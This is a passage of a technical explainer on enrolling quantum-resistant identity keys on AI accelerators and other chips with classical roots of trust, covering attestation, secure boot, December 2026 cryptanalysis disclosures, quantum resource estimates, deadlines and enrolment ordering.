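# Enrolling Post-Quantum Keys on Chips with Classical Roots of Trust

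## What a chip's identity key proves, and what early enrolment would add

Many data-centre processors hold a unique private cryptographic key, which the manufacturer puts into the silicon. The chip uses this key to prove its identity to a remote computer. The proofs are classical signatures, which are digital signatures based on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could forge them. Post-quantum enrolment is a proposed remedy for chips already in service. Each chip creates a second key, designed to resist quantum computers, and certifies it with the first key while the first key can still be trusted. Someone then records the result where nobody can alter it later. The proposal is mainly relevant to accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, because their buyers and several governments now want to be able to identify individual accelerators for years after they are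 sold.

### How a chip proves which chip it is

A signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. The holder uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. If a single letter of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message, not who signed it or when.

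A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The signer also has a public key, which may have a certificate signed by someone else, so certificates form chains. A chain ends in a root certificate, which its own holder signs and which the checking party must already have from a source it trusts.

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre accelerator on sale since 2022, has a chain of five certificates. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs the design from patents, a company talk, forum posts and the open part of NVIDIA's driver, and marks which parts are guesses. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into the chip's fuses, which can't be changed once set. NVIDIA's root certificate authenticates a certificate for the H100 model,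 which authenticates the certificate of the authority that certifies new chips, which in turn authenticates the individual chip's Device Identity Certificate. The chip signs the fifth certificate itself, using its device identity key to certify a separate attestation key, which signs the chip's day-to-day reports.

Those reports, called attestations, are signed accounts of the chip's identity and its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware). They record the firmware as measurements, each of which is a hash of a piece of firmware, taken before that piece runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash, so a matching hash identifies the firmware.

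A check on the H100 runs roughly as follows. The verifier, a program in the customer's protected virtual machine, fetches the certificate chain. It replaces the root certificate supplied by the driver with its own copy, since someone may have tampered with the driver. It checks each signature in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Then it requests the report, which holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component or setting, and checks the report's signature. Finally, it downloads NVIDIA's lists of expected hashes, which have their own signatures and certificate chain, and compares them with the hashes in the report. Attestation protocols generally also have the verifier send a fresh random number for the device to sign along with the measurements. Without it, an attacker could replay a report made before the machine was compromised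 (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026, *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*).

NVIDIA therefore both endorses the devices and supplies the reference values for the comparison. Its manual for attesting network devices, *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, explicitly assigns the company both roles. It remains unclear which of the H100's internal processors produces the report. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's patents name one and its talk names another. They consider this immaterial for users, which seems right, but it would matter to anyone adding a second key beside the first.

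### The other signature: which firmware may run

Measuring firmware does not prevent bad firmware from running. Chips use a separate start-up check, called secure boot, to do that. D'Onghia and Lioy distinguish measured boot, which only records the hashes, from secure boot, which halts the machine if a signature fails.

The check begins in the boot ROM, the first code the chip runs, which is part of the silicon and cannot be rewritten after manufacture. The boot ROM verifies the vendor's signature on the firmware it loads next, that firmware verifies the next piece, and so on. The H100 starts with a small controller, the Foundation Security Processor, whose boot ROM authenticates the controller's own firmware. (On some boards an external security chip also checks this firmware.) The controller then verifies and starts the firmware of a second processor, which starts a third. Gu and colleagues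 could not see how this last step works and assume that it follows the same pattern.

The firmware has to pass this check because part of it comes from outside the chip. NVIDIA distributes that part with the driver, which sits on a host computer whose owner the customer may have no reason to trust. An attacker with access to the host could try to load a modified version. Only NVIDIA's private firmware signing key should be able to produce a signature that the boot ROM accepts. Attestation covers cases that secure boot misses, such as an old release that NVIDIA signed but later found to be faulty.

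So an H100 depends on two signatures, both of them classical, since its design predates the publication of the main post-quantum signature standards in 2024. They do different jobs:

- The chip makes one, with its device identity key. It supports the claim "this is chip X". A remote verifier checks it, and the verifier's owner can change the rules for accepting it at any time.
- NVIDIA makes the other, with its firmware signing key. It means "this firmware may run". The chip itself checks it at every start, by a rule that nobody can change.

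Someone who can forge the chip's signature can impersonate chip X remotely. The chip's identity claim also relies on the certificates higher up the chain, and forging one of those is worse because it would let someone invent chips that NVIDIA never made. Someone who can forge NVIDIA's firmware signature needs access to a real chip, but can then run any code they choose on it. The chip's design determines what that code could do to the keys inside. Enrolment addresses forgery of the chip's signature but doesn't change the boot ROM's rule for accepting firmware, and most of the doubts about the scheme come from that rule.

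### Who wants chips to have lasting identities

Cloud customers already use these identities. When someone rents an H100 on a stranger's machine to process medical records, attestation lets their software withhold the records until a genuine chip with current firmware has answered. Export-control authorities have a longer-term interest in chip identities. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, though Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Tavenner interviews, stresses how uncertain such figures are. Feldgoise and two co-authors compared five kinds of method for locating chips and judged only two options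 good enough: physical inspection, and a timing check in which trusted servers measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. The timing check shows that some device near the server replied, but an identity key is needed to show which chip it was. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends pairing timing checks with a central chip registry. Such a registry is of little use unless its entries can be matched to hardware.

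As of early December 2026, none of this was law in the United States, though it was close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require covered chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The bill allows software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits, so the Secretary could satisfy it without requiring a cryptographic identity. The industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA representatives privately said tracking was feasible, according to a congressman quoted in Newsroom America's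 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

On 30 November, NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programmes that will require specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool verifies the chips' identity as well as their location, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) puts its coverage at more than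 100,000 GPUs. A regulator who wants to know in several years' time where a chip has gone needs its identity to remain reliable for the chip's whole working life, rather than just for the length of a job, as a cloud customer does.

### Why a quantum computer breaks the signatures and spares the hashes

Classical signatures depend on calculations that are easy to do but impractically slow to reverse. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor N can compute the private key. In an elliptic-curve scheme, the private key is a number d, and the public key is a point Q, the sum of d copies of a fixed point G. Anyone who can compute d from Q has the private key.

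Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could do both, because each problem contains a hidden repeating pattern. For N = 15, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, each share a factor with 15, and those factors are 3 and 5. When N is of realistic size, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can evaluate the sequence over an enormous range of positions at once and extract the length with an operation called the quantum Fourier transform. In the elliptic-curve case, xG + yQ keeps its value when x rises by d and y falls by 1, so finding the repeat reveals d. Shor's algorithm needs only the public key as input, so a forger needs no physical access to the chip.

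Hash functions and random secret keys have no such pattern. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's algorithm, a faster form of trial and error that searches 2ⁿ possibilities in about 2ⁿᐟ² steps. A 256-bit secret would then be about as hard to find as a 128-bit secret is today, which is still out of reach. D'Onghia and Lioy therefore call for longer hashes in measured boot (SHA-384 or above) and new algorithms for all signatures. The two main replacements are ML-DSA, which relies on problems about geometric lattices, and SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions alone. Many existing chips also contain a device secret, a random value fixed at manufacture, that survives quantum attack and from which they can derive new keys.

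### Trust now, forge later

Most public warnings about quantum computers concern encryption. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Signatures don't have this problem because they don't conceal anything. If a customer checks an H100's report this year and then sends the chip data, that decision remains sound even if someone can forge the chip's signature later.

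A classical signature becomes dangerous to trust after its forgery date, the unknown first day on which someone can forge it. *The Signature Supply Chain*, an article on the industry site PostQuantum.com, calls this risk "trust now, forge later". Devices and organisations go on accepting the old signatures, and an attacker can impersonate anyone from the first successful forgery onwards. The article expects signatures to fail suddenly, whereas encryption would weaken slowly. D'Onghia and Lioy write instead that attackers can harvest signatures now and attack them retroactively. Harvesting adds little, since a forger needs only the public key, but the attack can be retroactive because a signature does not prove its own date. After the forgery date, a genuine certificate from 2026 looks exactly like a forgery backdated to 2026, so genuine old signatures lose their value as evidence along with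 new ones.

### The proposal

Early enrolment tries to rescue some of that evidence beforehand. It has four steps.

1. **Generate.** The chip creates a post-quantum key pair and keeps the private key inside.
2. **Certify.** The chip signs the new public key with its classical key, which ties the new key to chip X.
3. **Record.** A responsible body enters the certification in a registry, its list of enrolled chips and keys, or in a transparency log, a public append-only record in which anyone can check that an entry is present and that nobody has removed or changed one.
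4. **Check later.** Once classical signatures are worthless, a verifier looks up chip X, takes the post-quantum public key from the entry, and asks the chip to sign a fresh random number with the matching private key.

If the certification existed by a certain date, and nobody could forge its signature on that date, then the signature came from the device identity key of chip X. This conclusion holds even if classical signatures can be forged by the time someone checks it. Establishing the first premise requires a record that is still trustworthy at that point, so the record has to rely on hashes and post-quantum signatures, or on copies held by many parties. The second premise is a judgement about the state of technology on a past date, and it could be wrong, because whoever first learns to forge signatures has good reason to keep it secret.

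The second step is similar to what an H100 already does in ordinary use, when its device identity key certifies another key, the attestation key. Enrolment would have the chip do much the same for a post-quantum key, and would add the dated record. The argument cannot establish that the new private key has stayed inside chip X since enrolment, because that depends on the firmware and therefore on the boot ROM's check.

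No published text seems to set out all four steps for AI chips, but several contain parts. Gu and colleagues describe how a chip would certify a new key. D'Onghia and Lioy examine which post-quantum algorithms to use for secure boot and attestation, and IAPS proposes a central registry for location checks. *The Signature Supply Chain* argues for urgency but is pessimistic about hardware already in the field. It argues that when an ordinary computer's security module is a soldered chip, the algorithm of its identity key cannot be patched, so the device stays vulnerable until it is replaced. It advises buyers to stop procuring devices whose signature checks cannot be upgraded.

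Enrolment depends on the article's verdict being only partly right. The chip's original key can never change, but it can certify a successor while its signatures can still be trusted, and that may be enough to identify the chip. The verdict still holds for which firmware may run, because a new identity key doesn't change the boot ROM. The rest of the proposal has to come from standards for certificates and public logs, vendors' documentation, and industries that have had to replace keys in devices they had already sold.

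## How much time is left to enrol

The deadline for enrolling a chip is the date when an attacker can first forge signatures from the key inside it or from any of the manufacturer's keys higher up its certificate chain. This date varies between chips because manufacturers chose different algorithms and key sizes. It depends on the most capable attacker, who may never disclose that they can forge signatures.

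A classical attack, meaning a better mathematical method running on ordinary computers, would end the enrolment period just as completely as a quantum attack, because a verifier cannot determine how a forger obtained a private key. Most planning has assumed that this attacker will need a quantum computer, but in the first week of December 2026 a classical attack became the more urgent possibility.

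### The disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its new reason was that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agency called this, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". It also warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys and code on which a device's other checks rest), which are central to enrolment, "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". It said owners should plan to replace equipment where necessary.

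In a second, less alarming statement the same day, ONCD (the White House cyber office), NSA, and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) judged, after consulting the companies, that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the faster transition.

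*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed but saw "no immediate threat". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept to its 2025 timetable. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and recommended a "measured approach" for most others, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

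None of these bodies named an algorithm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the experts who could explain the danger were staying quiet, and asked whether the NSA had already known of it. No public evidence shows whether it had, but this is the right question to ask about a forgery date, because the NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, and so has reasons to disclose a weakness and reasons to keep it secret.

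The most direct account came on 5 December from Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), which said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they are bringing the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

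The companies are also withholding the exact discovery timelines. That may be sensible for now, but someone checking an old enrolment in 2035 will want to know when forgery first became possible, which depends partly on those timelines. Because two laboratories made the discovery independently, it is also more likely that somebody else has made it or soon will. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

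The post-quantum keys that chips would move to seem unaffected. NIST (2026), the US institute that publishes the post-quantum standards, assessed Anthropic's reported results and remains confident in the standards. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their findings do not affect these standards and that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices.

### Are 256-bit curves already weak?

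Most elliptic-curve signatures in hardware use one of two standard curves, P-256 and P-384. The numbers are the sizes of the curves' arithmetic in bits. The best published classical attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps against P-256 and 2¹⁹² against P-384, both too many to be feasible. Until this December, a chip's choice of curve made little difference to anyone's plans.

Within hours of the warning, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, argued in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that P-256 and the other common 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". His main evidence was a list in the NSA's technical advisory of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list includes every elliptic curve for ordinary signatures except the larger P-384 and P-521. It also includes pairing-based cryptography,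 which mostly uses groups of about 256 bits, but not RSA. Elsewhere the advisory recommends P-384 or 3072-bit RSA for new root certificates, and allows 2048-bit RSA where old equipment needs it. Valsorda also inferred that the attack is classical, because AI companies disclosed it and nobody mentioned a major advance in quantum hardware.

Ryan Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, read the same list with less confidence in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026). He pointed out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3072 bits, so the new advisory would recommend them with or without a new attack. He guessed that the NSA knows how slowly governments replace equipment and wanted to pressure suppliers.

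That explains the recommendations better than it explains the tolerance for RSA-2048. NIST rates P-256 as about as strong as RSA-3072, so RSA-2048 should be weaker than P-256. Garrett (2026) noticed the mismatch in *What do we do with keys?* and offered the innocent explanation that some deployed software supports nothing stronger than RSA-2048, while the NSA may not know of any that supports P-256 but not P-384. The other explanation is that P-256 has become weaker than RSA-2048.

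Google's next move supported the second explanation. On 3 December, *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities (organisations that sign other people's certificates) whose keys use P-256. Hurst's follow-up, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), reports that about 23% of the web's unexpired certificates depend on such a key, and that Google's own authority issued most of them. Hurst now wrote that Chrome's rule "backs Filippo", though nobody had yet disclosed what the advance was.

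The quantum threat alone can't explain the rule. Hurst explains that the consensus was that a quantum computer would break P-256 and P-384 together, so the larger curve would offer no extra protection against one. A company that spends December moving from P-256 to P-384 presumably has a classical attack in mind. Cryptographers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had not learned what the discoveries were, but they assumed a substantial classical advance against at least one widely used system. They thought it could be an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets from well-resourced states, according to the German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026).

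Mozilla's reading is compatible with the agencies' denial of an "immediate and widespread" threat because, as Valsorda also observed, an attack can be immediate without being widespread. Even a limited attack is a concern for export control, because the likely forger is a state or somebody working for one, and a few thousand advanced accelerators are a valuable target.

P-384 and RSA may not be safe for long either. In a post that Tsai reproduces, Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery, told people to assume that it concerned "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Prince may have been simplifying for a general audience, since replacing everything is the right advice either way. Valsorda treats P-384 and RSA as stopgaps and is planning for attacks on them to improve within weeks or months. The evidence supports treating P-256 as weakened,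 and P-384 and RSA as usable but uncertain.

### What a forgery would cost

"Weakened" covers everything from an attack a student could run to one that would take a national laboratory a year. Chrome's rule gives some clues. In a web certificate chain, intermediate certificates link the root to the website's own certificate, called the leaf. Chrome will reject P-256 keys in roots and intermediates but accept them in leaves for now, though Google urges site owners to replace those too.

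Garrett tries to set bounds on the strength of P-256 from these choices. Chrome will continue to accept intermediates with RSA-2048 keys, so P-256 is probably now weaker than RSA-2048. It accepts P-256 leaves but refuses RSA-1024 ones, so P-256 may still be stronger than RSA-1024. On NIST's scale, an attack on P-256 would then take between 2⁸⁰ and 2¹¹² steps. Garrett concedes that the lower bound is shaky. Chrome may accept P-256 leaves only because a stolen leaf key harms just one site and there are too many leaves to replace by March.

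Suppose, for illustration, that the new method reduces the exponent by a third. Breaking P-256 would then take about 2⁸⁵ steps, which a rich state might consider attempting, and breaking P-384 would take 2¹²⁸, as many as P-256 was previously supposed to require. An attack roughly like this would explain why the authorities still accept P-384 as an interim choice, though other kinds of attack would also fit the public facts.

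Garrett then compares the cost of breaking P-256 with the cost of stealing a key from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that holds a computer's identity keys. Extracting a private key from a TPM costs perhaps a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. As long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key inside a TPM is probably still safer than a strong key in an ordinary file. Garrett has no idea what breaking P-256 costs, and so can't complete the comparison.

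For enrolment, the comparison means that the security of a chip's classical signature has always been limited by the cheapest way of obtaining its key. A smuggler who holds a chip and can extract its key for $30,000 has no use for a million-dollar mathematical attack. But extraction requires having the chip, damages it or ties it up for a while, and must be repeated for each chip. The mathematical attack needs only the public key, so a forger can use it on thousands of chips from another continent.

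In *Random Walks Revisited* (2001), Fabian Kuhn and René Struik showed that with the standard method for elliptic curves, breaking a hundred keys on the same curve takes about ten times as much work as breaking one. It is unknown whether the undisclosed method has the same property.

A manufacturer's intermediate key is an even better target. If breaking a P-256 key costs $1 million (an invented figure), an attacker who breaks an authority's key can certify 10,000 imaginary chips at $100 each, while one who breaks a single chip's key can impersonate only that chip. Chrome's distinction between intermediates and leaves therefore applies to hardware too, except that in hardware the intermediate key is easier to replace. The manufacturer can't change the device identity key in the silicon, but it can create a stronger authority key and issue new certificates for the chips' existing public keys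 without touching the chips. Manufacturers whose authorities use P-256 should do this before enrolment starts, or at least alongside it.

### The quantum estimates

The older threat has also come closer, because researchers keep reducing the number of physical qubits needed to run Shor's algorithm. Physical qubits are the error-prone hardware elements of a quantum computer. A machine has to combine many of them to get one logical qubit reliable enough for a long calculation, so most of the reduction comes from better error correction and more efficient circuits.

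In 2019, the standard estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. Craig Gidney of Google reduced the qubit count to under a million in *How to Factor 2048 Bit RSA Integers with Less Than a Million Noisy Qubits* (2025). In March 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, by Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, estimated the resources needed to break Bitcoin's 256-bit curve, which is the same size as P-256. The same month, Cain and colleagues examined P-256 in *Shor's Algorithm Is Possible with as Few as 10,000 Reconfigurable Atomic Qubits*. They assumed a machine built from individual atoms, which runs more slowly but needs far fewer qubits because it can bring distant ones together.

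| Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 (Gidney) | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting grid, 0.1% error per operation, one error-correction cycle per microsecond |
| 256-bit curve (Babbush and colleagues) | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Superconducting grid, 0.1% error per operation |
| P-256 (Cain and colleagues) | About 26,000 | Days | Movable atoms, more compact error correction |

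Roetteler, Naehrig and colleagues found in *Quantum Resource Estimates for Computing Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2017) that breaking P-384 takes about 1.5 times as many logical qubits as breaking P-256 and 3.6 times as many of the most resource-intensive operations. Their absolute numbers are out of date, but a ratio of that size would delay an attacker only briefly, since anybody who can build the smaller machine will probably soon build the larger one.

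No publicly known quantum computer can run any of these attacks yet. The estimates assume that engineers can keep hundreds of thousands of qubits (or tens of thousands of atoms) working together for the whole calculation at error rates they have reached only on small devices. The estimates are also upper bounds on the resources needed, and each new paper has tended to lower them. A P-384 key protects a chip well if the December discovery is as narrow as Valsorda thinks, but hardly better than a P-256 key if a quantum computer capable of these attacks arrives first.

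### Official deadlines

Governments and companies have set dates for finishing the move to post-quantum cryptography, and several of these dates moved in 2026.

- **1 January 2027:** New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, under the NSA's list of approved algorithms, called CNSA 2.0.
- **15 March 2027:** Chrome stops trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys.
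- **First half of 2027:** Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish migrating their own systems.
- **2029:** Google's target for its own migration, which it set earlier in 2026.
- **2030:** US federal agencies must complete the transition. An executive order of June 2026 brought this forward from 2035, as Otto reports, and Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, issued the instructions to agencies two days later.
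- **1 January 2031:** British organisations with high-value data or critical systems should have finished their most important migration work.

NIST's draft transition plan, IR 8547, proposed in November 2024 to deprecate RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallow all classical signatures after 2035. The executive order has since superseded the 2035 date for federal agencies.

Except for Chrome's, these dates are compromises between the danger and the time that large organisations need to replace things, so they are weak evidence of when forgery will become possible. Hurst gives a discouraging example of how slowly large organisations change. After publishing guidance and running a pilot, the US government ordered its agencies to sign their internet domain records by December 2009. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST's scans still find unsigned federal domains.

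It would be a mistake for a chip registry to adopt 2030 as its deadline. An agency that migrates late can still install new keys after the old ones have failed, though the interval is dangerous. A chip that enrols late can sign its new key only with the old one, whose signatures no longer prove anything, so somebody would have to establish the chip's identity by other means, such as physical inspection.

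### Which chips should go first

An AI server usually contains several chips with their own identities: the accelerators, the host processor and often a TPM. They don't all use the same kind of key.

NVIDIA documents P-384 signatures for its data-centre accelerators, including the H100. AMD also prescribes P-384 for its Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, which signs its server processors' attestations, and 4096-bit RSA for the authorities above it. Intel chose P-256 for the corresponding key in SGX and TDX, its technologies for protected computing, and specifies it for the platform certificates up to the root. Garrett writes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256.

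| Chip family | Key that identifies the chip | Authorities above it | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel server processors (SGX, TDX) | P-256 | P-256 | First |
| Older TPMs | P-256 or RSA-2048 | Varies by manufacturer | First if P-256 only |
| NVIDIA data-centre accelerators | P-384 | P-384 | After the P-256 chips |
| AMD server processors (SEV-SNP) | P-384 | RSA-4096 | After the P-256 chips |

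The accelerators that most interest regulators are therefore in the better half of the table, but the machines around them may not be. This matters for the accelerators too, because the H100's verifier runs on the host processor. If the host is an Intel chip, the customer's trust in the verifier rests on P-256, no matter how sound the accelerator's own signature is.

For TPMs with both RSA-2048 and P-256 keys, the RSA key is the better choice for enrolment if the manufacturer has certified it. Garrett notes that RSA signing is much slower than P-256 signing on these chips, which is a nuisance when every network connection needs a signature. Speed hardly matters for enrolment, though, because it needs the old key only once or a few times.

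Key size shouldn't be the only criterion for deciding which chips to enrol first. A chip about to leave for a country where inspectors can't follow it should be enrolled early, even if it has a P-384 key, because a late enrolment there would be hard to repair. It may already be too late to enrol P-256 chips securely against the best-equipped attackers. Enrolling them is still worthwhile because their certifications provide assurance against anyone who can't break P-256, but a registry should record the algorithm with each entry so that later verifiers can judge these entries separately.

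### What a delay costs

The effect of waiting can be put into numbers, provided nobody mistakes them for a forecast. Suppose an operator enrols an equal share of its chips at the start of each month for n months, and that each month there is a probability p that forgery becomes possible. The first batch is certain to be in time. The second is in time if forgery did not arrive in the first month, which has probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. If the whole programme starts d months late, every batch has to survive those months as well. Averaging over the batches gives the expected share of chips enrolled in time:

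**share = (1 − p)ᵈ × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] ÷ (n × p)**

This example assumes a 24-month rollout and a 1% chance each month that the classical root of trust is broken, both chosen for illustration. If the rollout starts immediately, about 89% of chips are expected to be enrolled in time: (1 − 0.99²⁴) ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.893. Starting a year later multiplies that share by 0.99¹², or about 0.886, which lowers it to about 79%. Starting immediately and finishing in 12 months would enrol about 95%.

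The outcomes behind these averages vary widely. If enrolment starts immediately, there is a 79% chance that every chip enrols before forgery becomes possible. In the remaining cases, forgery becomes possible partway through, and every later enrolment is too late. If enrolment starts a year later, the chance that every chip enrols in time falls to 70%, and there is an 11% chance that forgery becomes possible before the first chip enrols. The operator may not notice, because if the forger keeps quiet, enrolment continues as usual and nothing marks the late entries. Choosing a verifier's cut-off date under this uncertainty is a separate problem.

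The formula also assumes that nobody can forge the signature at the start. If there is already a 20% chance that somebody can, the 89% falls to 71%, and enrolling faster cannot recover the difference. After December 2026, it would be hard to defend putting that chance at zero for P-256.

The order of enrolment matters because some keys are at higher risk than others. Suppose half the chips have P-256 keys with a monthly risk of 3%, the other half have P-384 keys with a monthly risk of 0.5%, and each half takes a year to enrol. If the P-256 chips go first, about 85% of them and 92% of the P-384 chips are enrolled in time, or 88% overall. If the P-384 chips go first, 97% of them are enrolled in time but only 59% of the P-256 chips are, or 78% overall. On these invented figures, choosing the wrong order reduces the share enrolled in time by about as much as starting a year late.

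## Creating a quantum-resistant key inside a deployed chip

A chip's place in the queue matters only if the chip can create a post-quantum key. Only the manufacturer can add that ability, because the boot ROM accepts only firmware the manufacturer has signed.

### What the hardware needs

The part of the chip that handles the device identity key, here called the security processor, needs:

- firmware that the manufacturer can still update
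- a sound source of random numbers, or a device secret from which to compute the key
- enough working memory to run the new algorithm
- storage that the rest of the system can't read, unless the chip recomputes the key at every start

A bad random source is easy to miss, because a predictable key looks like any other. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues collected public keys from millions of internet hosts and computed the private keys for about one in 200 of the hosts that offered encrypted web connections. Most of these hosts were routers and similar devices that had generated their keys at first start-up, before gathering enough randomness. A router's owner can replace a weak key at any time, but a chip can enrol a replacement only before the forgery date.

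If the manufacturer computes the new key from the classical device identity key, a secret number already in the fuses, an attacker who breaks the classical key obtains that number and can compute the new key too. Computing the new key from a device secret avoids this weakness, even if the manufacturer also derived the classical key from that secret, as long as the derivation used a one-way function. The attacker then recovers only the function's output and can't work back to the secret.

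### Which chips can enrol

| Outcome | Hardware | Where the new private key lives |
|---|---|---|
| Can enrol | Security processor with updatable firmware, private memory, and a device secret or protected storage | Inside the security processor |
| Can enrol with weaker protection | Classical key in a fixed security chip, with an ordinary processor beside it | In the ordinary processor's memory or flash |
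| Cannot enrol | Fixed functions and no suitable processor nearby, or a manufacturer that no longer issues firmware | Nowhere |

The H100 probably belongs in the top row, because NVIDIA can update the firmware on the chip's security processors through the driver. The reconstruction by Gu and colleagues doesn't establish whether those processors have enough private memory for the new algorithms, or whether the fuses hold a device secret separate from the identity key. NVIDIA could answer both questions briefly, and a regulator planning a registry should ask them early.

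TPMs are better documented because their standards now include post-quantum keys. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body that writes those standards, published version 1.85 of its TPM Library specification in March 2026. According to the TCG's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*, this version supports ML-DSA signatures. It also supports ML-KEM, a lattice method for exchanging secret keys, in the endorsement key that identifies each TPM.

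The Library describes everything a TPM can do, and a companion profile, PTP 1.07, lists what a TPM in a PC must do. ML-DSA has been mandatory since that version, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026). The group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* notes that the profile also had to enlarge the channel between the TPM and the computer. Other old chips may also have channels that are too small. For example, a chip with a 4 KB message buffer can't return the largest ML-DSA signature, which is 4,627 bytes, in one piece.

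*Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (Trusted Computing Group, 2026) calls a TPM "PQC-ready" if it meets the profile, and "PQC-upgradable" if it falls short but can be securely upgraded in the field by a process that is itself quantum-safe. Enrolment mostly concerns upgradable TPMs, since ready ones are new. In August 2026, TCG had no certification programme for either claim. In *Quantum-Ready Hardware May Not Be What It Seems* (Underhill, 2026), security executive Denis Calderone calls readiness a testable fact and upgradability "a vendor roadmap promise about the future". A registry should therefore count an upgradable TPM as eligible only once the upgrade exists.

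Some TPMs are programs rather than separate chips, and developers have already added post-quantum keys to them. wolfSSL's *ML-DSA and ML-KEM for Software TPM 2.0 on Embedded Targets* describes one that runs on small microcontrollers and gains all three sizes of ML-DSA through a software update, with no change to the circuit board. wolfSSL has since added the matching commands to its client library, according to its *wolfTPM Post-Quantum Cryptography Release*. Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy used such a key for attestation in *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation*. They ran a software TPM with ML-DSA-87 inside TrustZone, a protected area of Arm processors, and connected it to Keylime, a widely used attestation system.

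These projects show that ordinary processors can do the work and that existing attestation software can accept the result, but not that any manufacturer has added a post-quantum identity to accelerators already in data centres. wolfSSL acknowledges that a software TPM resists physical attack less well than a separate chip. TrustZone keeps the operating system away from the key but doesn't protect it from someone with laboratory equipment.

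### When the new key has to live outside the security chip

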